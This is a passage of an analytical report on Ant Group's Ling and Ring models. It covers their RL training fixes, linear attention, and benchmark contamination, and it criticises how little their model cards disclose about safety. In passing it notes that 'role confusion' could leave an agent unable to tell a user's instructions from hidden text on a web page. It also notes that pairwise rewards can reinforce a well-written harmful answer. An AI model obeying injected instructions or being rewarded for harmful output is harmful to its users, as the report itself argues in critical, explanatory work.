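| 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.2 | Drops | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | Keeps | 0.879 |

IcePop drops the third token, although both engines give it a very low probability, and keeps the fourth, for which their probabilities differ by 40 percentage points. A limit on divergence would keep the third and drop the fourth. Li and colleagues used KPop to train Ring-2.6-1T.

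Masking does not address the underlying cause, and the Ling Team acknowledges that small numerical differences remained a possible source of instability in Ring-1T. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) presents a more direct remedy, called R3, which makes the training and inference engines select the same experts. R3 cut the number of tokens with large gaps roughly tenfold.

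Another Ant team, Han, Tang and colleagues (2025), went further in *Every Attention Matters*. They compared the engines layer by layer and removed the differences they found, for example by replacing a sorting function that could break ties between experts inconsistently. Before these repairs, the same token could in extreme cases have a probability of 0 in one engine and 1 in the other. They write that the training method itself needed no further changes after the repairs. Their report has the same date as Ring-1T's and covers much smaller models, so Ant had not yet shown that such repairs would be enough at a trillion parameters.

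### Ring models with linear attention

Long reasoning also takes a lot of computation. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work and memory required grow with the length of the answer. According to InclusionAI (2025), Ant released a small trial model with linear attention, Ring-lite-linear-preview, in April 2025. Ring-mini-linear-2.0 and Ring-flash-linear-2.0 followed that autumn.

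For each token, attention computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Ordinary attention stores the key and value of every earlier token. Linear attention adds them to a single table M and then discards them:

Mₜ = λMₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ

oₜ = qₜMₜ

At token t, the model shrinks the old table by a factor λ, adds the product of the new key and value, and then uses the query to read the output o from the table. The table never grows. Based on the published layer sizes, the table in one linear layer of Ring-flash-linear-2.0 holds 524,288 numbers. An ordinary layer stores 1,024 numbers per token, so it needs more memory than the linear layer once the text passes 512 tokens. At 128K tokens (131,072), it needs 256 times as much.

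The drawback of linear attention is that it blurs information from earlier text. With λ = 0.99, a token 100 places back keeps 37% of its original weight, and one 1,000 places back keeps 0.004%. The models use different values of λ in different parts of each layer, so some information lasts longer, but everything still shares one table. Han and colleagues acknowledge that purely linear models are worse at retrieval, meaning finding a particular detail in earlier text, so they kept some ordinary attention layers, which can look up any token exactly. Ring-mini-linear-2.0 has one for every four linear layers, and Ring-flash-linear-2.0 has one for every seven. In the researchers' small-scale experiments, the mixture reached a lower loss than ordinary attention alone for the same training budget.

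So the larger model has 28 linear layers and four ordinary ones. At 128K tokens it stores a little over an eighth of what 32 ordinary layers would, almost all of it in the four ordinary layers.

Han and colleagues converted the Ling 2.0 base models instead of training new ones from scratch. They then trained the small model on another 600 billion tokens and the large one on another 1 trillion to recover performance lost in the conversion. The models regained more than 98% of the original performance in most categories, with small losses in reasoning and professional knowledge.

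Ant Group says the linear models cost a tenth as much to run as a dense model with 32 billion parameters, and less than half as much as the original Ring models. The comparison with the original Ring models is the fairer measure of linear attention, since those models already had the mixture-of-experts design. The linear models generate text faster than their predecessors only once an answer passes about 4,000 tokens, and are more than twice as fast at 64,000.

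The larger model's accuracy hardly changed: it scored 86.51% on AIME 2025, compared with 86.98% for the original. The smaller model lost 3 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 5 on DROP, a reading test. None of the 17 benchmarks requires finding a detail in a very long text, the task at which linear attention is weakest.

### The same design at a trillion parameters

In February 2026 Ant extended the one-to-seven ratio to its flagships. *Ling 2.5 1T*, a copy of that model's card, traces the design to Ring-flash-linear-2.0 and describes another conversion of the Ling 2.0 architecture. This time Ant also changed the remaining non-linear layers to multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses each token's keys and values before storing them but still keeps an entry for every token. The card wrongly expands MLA as "Multi-head Linear Attention", which would make every layer linear.

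SGLang's *Ring-2.5-1T*, a guide to running the model with SGLang, claims less than a tenth of the memory traffic and more than three times the output speed for texts over 32,000 tokens. However, SGLang's *Ling-2.5-1T* lists 63 billion active parameters, up from 51 billion in Ling-1T, and 29 trillion tokens of pretraining data, up from 20 trillion. The conversion probably explains much of the increase in parameters, because linear layers need separate keys and values where Ling 2.0 shared them. Short requests may therefore need more computation than before.

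Li and colleagues also made the 2.6 models by conversion, upgrading the Ling 2.0 base instead of training a new one from scratch. They kept LPO to train the models to convey more in fewer tokens. Ant Ling confirms that Ling-2.6-flash has the same one-to-seven mix of attention layers. Ling-3.0-flash was the first of the larger models to use mixed attention from the start of pretraining, with five linear layers for each MLA layer.

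### Safety information for the linear Ring models

The cards for the 2025 linear models mainly cover efficiency and set-up. inclusionAI's *Ring-mini-linear-2.0* describes an MIT-licensed model as performing like a dense model of about 8 billion parameters while using 1.6 billion, or 0.96 billion excluding the token tables. inclusionAI's *Ring flash linear 2.0* provides sample code for running the larger model and cites the technical report.

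The cited paper contains one sentence on safety. Han and colleagues write that they cleaned the supervised training data more strictly and removed toxic material "to ensure model safety and the authenticity of its capabilities". Their methods included matching short runs of words and comparing the meaning of texts, both of which can find material that resembles known examples. Han and colleagues do not define toxic material or say how much they removed.

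Filtering alone also cannot ensure safety, because a model can learn to refuse harmful requests only if its training includes some. Han and colleagues list mathematics, coding, science, logic and "subjective tasks" as the subjects of reinforcement learning, and none of their 17 benchmarks measures harmful answers or over-refusal. Safety test results for the original Ring models would not apply to the linear models, because the linear models went through their own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

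## What the trillion-parameter releases disclose about safety, and what outsiders found

The documents for Ant's trillion-parameter flagships are longer than those for the linear models, but they too are almost entirely about capability. *Every Activation Boosted* lists 35 benchmarks for the finished Ling 2.0 models (it gives the total as 36, probably because one benchmark has two scores), and *Every Step Evolves* lists 26 for Ring-1T. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or has dangerous capabilities. None tests over-refusal either, so a bank cannot learn from the reports whether the models would answer an ordinary question about fraud.

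### The cards against the standard fields

The table compares inclusionAI's *Ling-1T* card and the Ring-1T card with the nine parts that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Three of the parts share a row.

| Part | Ling-1T card | Ring-1T card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Size, design, context length, licence | Size, design, context length, licence |
| Intended use | No section | No section |
| Factors (groups and conditions) | Nothing | Nothing |
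| Metrics, evaluation data, quantitative analyses | Comparisons with leading models | Comparisons with five models, plus two contests from 2025 |
| Training data | Over 20 trillion tokens, over 40% "reasoning-dense" in later stages; no sources | Filtering of benchmark questions; no sources |
| Ethical considerations | Nothing | Nothing |
| Caveats and recommendations | Costly attention, weak agentic ability, role confusion; sampling settings | Identity errors, mixed languages, repetition, costly attention |

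The missing "factors" matter most for people who use the models in languages other than English and Chinese. According to *Every Activation Boosted*, multilingual text made up 4% of the pretraining data, and about 3% of that was in Slavic languages, or roughly 24 billion of the 20 trillion tokens. The Ling Team tested its base models on four multilingual benchmarks but listed none for the finished models. A Polish speaker therefore can't tell how well Ling-1T works in Polish, or whether it refuses the same requests in Polish as in English.

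*Every Step Evolves* attributes Ring-1T's identity confusion and language mixing to impure data and too little regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting). Some of the fine-tuning data came from other language models, and a model trained on another model's answers can also learn to use that model's name. The sample code on the Ring-1T card works around the identity confusion by first telling the model that it is Ring and that inclusionAI created it.

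The "role confusion" mentioned on the Ling-1T card could be more serious, but inclusionAI doesn't define the term. It may mean only that the model sometimes gives the wrong name, which would be a nuisance. But if it means that the model loses track of who is speaking, it could become a security problem once the model uses tools, because an agent has to distinguish its user's instructions from text it finds on a web page.

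inclusionAI also recommends a program for fine-tuning Ring models, without warning that further training can weaken refusals.

### Competition scores and the contamination problem

Ring-1T scored 93.40% on AIME 2025, averaged over 64 attempts at each problem. GPT-5 scored 94.60%, and Qwen3-235B, the best open rival tested, scored 92.30%. Ring-1T's lead over Qwen3-235B is about a third of one problem on a 30-problem exam. Where a rival's developer had published its own score, the Ling Team used the higher of that score and its own measurement.

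Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, makes all such scores hard to trust. On the Ring-1T card, inclusionAI writes that it filtered out benchmark questions at every training stage by matching both text and meaning, but that completely removing older benchmarks remains a significant challenge. In the technical report, the Ling Team presents the same scores without this warning. For the fine-tuning data, it describes only hashing and exact text matching, which would miss a reworded question.

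To avoid contamination, the developers tested Ring-1T on problems from two 2025 contests. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals, with three attempts allowed, Ring-1T solved five problems, GPT-5 six and Gemini 2.5 Pro three. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Ring-1T solved problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 of six on its first attempt, which the team calls silver-medal level. Both contests ended before the October release, and neither the card nor the report gives a cut-off date for the training data, so some contamination is still possible.

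The IMO result also came partly from AWorld, Ant's framework for having several AI agents work on a problem together. *Every Step Evolves* gives conflicting accounts of problem 2. Its introduction describes a partial proof as part of a single submission, but its results section and the model card report a nearly complete proof on the third attempt.

The team prints one of the four solutions in full, and the proof has a gap. Problem 1 is to find how many of the n lines covering a triangular grid of points can be "sunny", meaning not horizontal, vertical or parallel to x + y = 0. Ring-1T's answer (0, 1 or 3) is correct. Its argument against an even number k of sunny lines is that the other n − k lines leave at least k(k + 1)/2 points uncovered and that each sunny line can cover at most k/2 of them.

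The limit of k/2 holds if the leftover points form a smaller triangle, but they don't always form one. For example, when n = 4 and k = 2, the two ordinary lines can be the row y = 2 and the column x = 2. Five points remain, including (1, 3) and (4, 1), and one sunny line passes through both of these, although the limit is one point. Two sunny lines still can't cover all five points, so this case doesn't contradict the answer, but Ring-1T's proof doesn't cover every arrangement.

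Each IMO problem is worth seven points, and the silver cut-off in 2025 was 28. Four perfect solutions score exactly 28, so one deduction would mean bronze unless partial credit on another problem offset it. Ring-1T is clearly strong at mathematics, but the silver medal is the Ling Team's own estimate, and the team does not mention any official marking.

### What "alignment" means in the reports

The Ling Team uses "alignment" for a group of benchmarks that measure how well a model satisfies users. In AI safety, the word usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers and users intend without causing harm. In Arena-Hard, a language model judges whether an answer to a difficult user request beats a reference answer. WritingBench and Creative Writing grade prose. MultiChallenge tests models in long conversations, and IFEval tests whether they follow precise instructions, such as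 a minimum word count. The team lists IFEval under alignment for Ring-1T but not for Ling-1T, and does the reverse with MultiChallenge.

The rivals below are the best-scoring of the other models in each report. The two reports used different rivals.

| Benchmark | Ling-1T | Best rival | Ring-1T | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2 (win rate) | 75.83 | 74.46 | 81.59 | 82.91 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 89.24 | 87.01 | 85.40 | 89.69 |
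| WritingBench | 89.40 | 87.59 | – | – |
| MultiChallenge | 58.24 | 51.28 | 50.92 | 69.60 |
| IFEval | 86.11 | 90.99 | about 85 | 95.38 |

The scores support the claim that people would like the models' writing, but they are weaker for following instructions. Ring-1T came last of five models on IFEval, which the Ling Team omits when it discusses "human alignment" in the text. Ring-1T also scored below Ling-1T on three of the four benchmarks they have in common, although both were built from the same base model. Long reasoning improved mathematics far more than it improved instruction following.

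None of these tests would reveal a dangerous model. One that wrote an excellent phishing email on request could do well on all five.

HealthBench, an OpenAI test that grades answers in realistic health conversations, comes closer to measuring harm. Ring-1T scored 57.93%, behind GPT-5's 67.20% and ahead of the other three models. The Ling Team says this suggests "viability for complex healthcare tasks", which is generous because an average does not show how often the advice was dangerous. Ling-1T's score on MedXpertQA, a test of expert medical knowledge, is another reason for caution. It scored 22.33%, about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 44.82%, although its fine-tuning data included medical tasks.

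### Traces of safety work in training

According to the Ring-1T report, the Ling Team cleaned the fine-tuning data in four steps, the second of which removed samples containing toxic or harmful information. The report does not define "toxic" or "harmful" or state how much data was removed. Mathematics, science and code made up 92% of the final data, so any examples of how to handle a dangerous request would mostly have to be in the remaining 8%.

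Safety is one of the stated aims of general reinforcement learning, the last stage of Ring-1T's training, along with human alignment, instruction following, creative writing and usability. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 80 questions, for a total of 640, a sixth of the number per step in the reasoning stage. The team does not give the number of steps, so the total amount of general training is unknown.

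The data sources listed for this stage include two datasets for training the model to follow precise instructions, a translation dataset, general chat data, questions from Zhihu and Stack Overflow, and two collections of votes by real users on chatbot answers. None is a safety dataset. The votes probably cover some harmful requests, but people vote for the answer they prefer, and a user who wanted help with a scam would be unlikely to vote for a refusal. The team may have added safety questions without listing them, but it reports no results from any.

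For Ling models, the equivalent stage uses the Group Arena Reward (GAR), described in *Every Activation Boosted*. The model writes several answers to the same open-ended request. A second language model compares every pair, and each answer's results add up to its reward. Comparing two answers is easier than scoring one on its own, so the rewards should be less noisy. The Ling Team credits GAR with 2% to 10% better consistency scores in open-ended evaluations, but does not describe the experiment.

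Suppose the model writes four answers that win three, two, one and zero comparisons. If the training program standardises these rewards as it does for LPO, the advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. The best answer always gets a positive advantage, even if all four are bad. If all four explain how to run a scam, training makes the best-written explanation more likely.

The outcome therefore depends on the referee's criteria. Its guidelines, called RubriX, cover clarity, coherence, creativity, emotional resonance, instruction following and subject-matter accuracy. Safety is not a named dimension, and a refusal would score badly on instruction following. But the list may be incomplete, and the referee may have learned to favour refusals in its own training. The Ling Team also does not say whether this stage included harmful requests.

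The Ling 2.0 report uses the word "safety" to refer to the arithmetic of training. The team trained the models in the compact FP8 number format, built a "safeguard system" to watch for rounding errors, and says it turned "low-precision training safety" into measurable indicators. The report has no comparable measures for the safety of what the models write.

### Where the cards differ from the reports

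The Ling-1T card describes this FP8 training less exactly than the report does. On the card, inclusionAI states that FP8 changed the loss by at most 0.1% over 1 trillion tokens, compared with BF16, a 16-bit format. In the report, the difference stays within 0.25% and averages about 0.1% over 900 billion tokens, so the card presents an average as a maximum. Even 0.25% is small, and the discrepancy has no bearing on safety, but the report is the better source for a precise figure.

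inclusionAI also credits Ling-1T with "exceptional efficiency and interpretability". Interpretability normally means that people can work out how a model reaches its output. Neither the card nor the report describes an experiment on it, so the claim has nothing behind it.

In a later card, inclusionAI names IcePop as the algorithm that stabilised Ring-2.6-1T's training, but Li and colleagues report using its replacement, KPop.

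### The 2.5 and 2.6 flagships

Ant Group announced the 2.5 flagships in February 2026 as a comprehensive upgrade and another step towards artificial general intelligence. The 2.6 models followed within months, and the main change was a greater focus on agents. inclusionAI's model card *Ling-2.6-1T* calls the model "production-ready" for agent work and says it works with coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. These tools can edit files and run commands on a user's computer.

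Neither 2.6 model card has safety results. For Ling-2.6-1T, inclusionAI lists three areas for improvement: token efficiency, consistency over long tasks, and occasional switches of language. Consistency over long tasks matters for a model presented as a production-ready agent. inclusionAI calls the language switching problem "dynamic alignment", using "alignment" in another sense.

The Ring-2.6-1T card has no limitations section and contains fewer warnings than the Ring-1T card, although inclusionAI now recommends the model for enterprise automation. The card reports 87.60 on PinchBench and 63.82 on Claw-Eval, two tests of agent tasks, and 95.32 on the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, where the model helps simulated customers. These tests are useful measures of competence, but they don't measure resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

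On its Hugging Face page, inclusionAI writes that "fairness, transparency, and collaboration" guide its work. These general values are less specific than the frontier safety policies that several leading developers publish, which name dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do if a model reaches them.

### Outside judgements

Outsiders have judged the models' capability and openness. On the Ling-2.6-1T card, inclusionAI quotes a score of 34 on the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The model used about 16 million output tokens in the tests. inclusionAI calls the score a significant leap over Ling-1T but does not give the older model's score beside it. The index combines tests of ability, so a high score would not mean that a model is safe.

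Press coverage of Ling-1T relied on Ant's own numbers. *All About Ant Group's Ling-1T, an Open, Non-Reasoning Model That Outperforms Closed Competitors*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model came first in every mathematics and reasoning benchmark tested. But in the technical report's fuller list, Ling-1T led on eight of nine mathematics benchmarks and four of five reasoning benchmarks. On HMMT 2025, another mathematics contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it 60.73% to 47.08%.

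The article also cited AIME 2025, where Ling-1T beat Gemini by 70.42% to 70.10%, a margin of a tenth of one problem, with Gemini's thinking set to the minimum. The article's criticism was better founded, because Ant had published only one agentic benchmark and admitted to limited performance in that area.

The European Open Source AI Index assesses how open AI models are. The pretraining data for the 2.5 generation is undisclosed, and the index's April 2026 entry also lists no training code, hardware information, preprint, peer-reviewed paper or datasheet (a document that describes a dataset). Ant has released AReaL, its general framework for reinforcement learning, but this does not amount to releasing the code and settings for a particular model. According to the index, the model card "contains some useful info", but the accompanying link leads to the card for Ring-1T, a generation older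 than the models in the entry, so the assessors may not have judged the newer cards.

The entry has no criterion for refusals, jailbreaks or censorship, so it provides no evidence about safety in either direction. It does point to fine-tuning data that Ant published, which anyone can search for harmful requests to see how the sample answers handle them.

### Whether a release note needs a safety test

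There is a reasonable case for leaving safety tests out of these documents. A model card on Hugging Face is mainly for engineers who want to run the model, and the two October reports are about efficient training. A product's safety also depends on the instructions, filters and tools added by the companies deploying the model, which Ant cannot test in advance. Ant may also have safety tests it hasn't published, since the Ling Team says it trained Ring-1T for safety and could hardly have done so without some way of scoring how safe its answers were.

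The case is weaker for open weights, because each owner who wants to know how the bare model behaves has to repeat the tests. Testing a trillion-parameter model takes a cluster of processors. The Ling Team also makes claims that go beyond engineering, suggesting that Ring-1T is viable for complex healthcare tasks and calling the model's balance of human preferences and ability "a critical advantage for real-world deployment".

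The team also knew that model reports can include safety results. Its two October reports cite OpenAI's system cards for o1 and GPT-5, which contain both safety evaluations and capability results. Seven months earlier, the team had published refusal and over-refusal scores for Ling-Plus in a single table.
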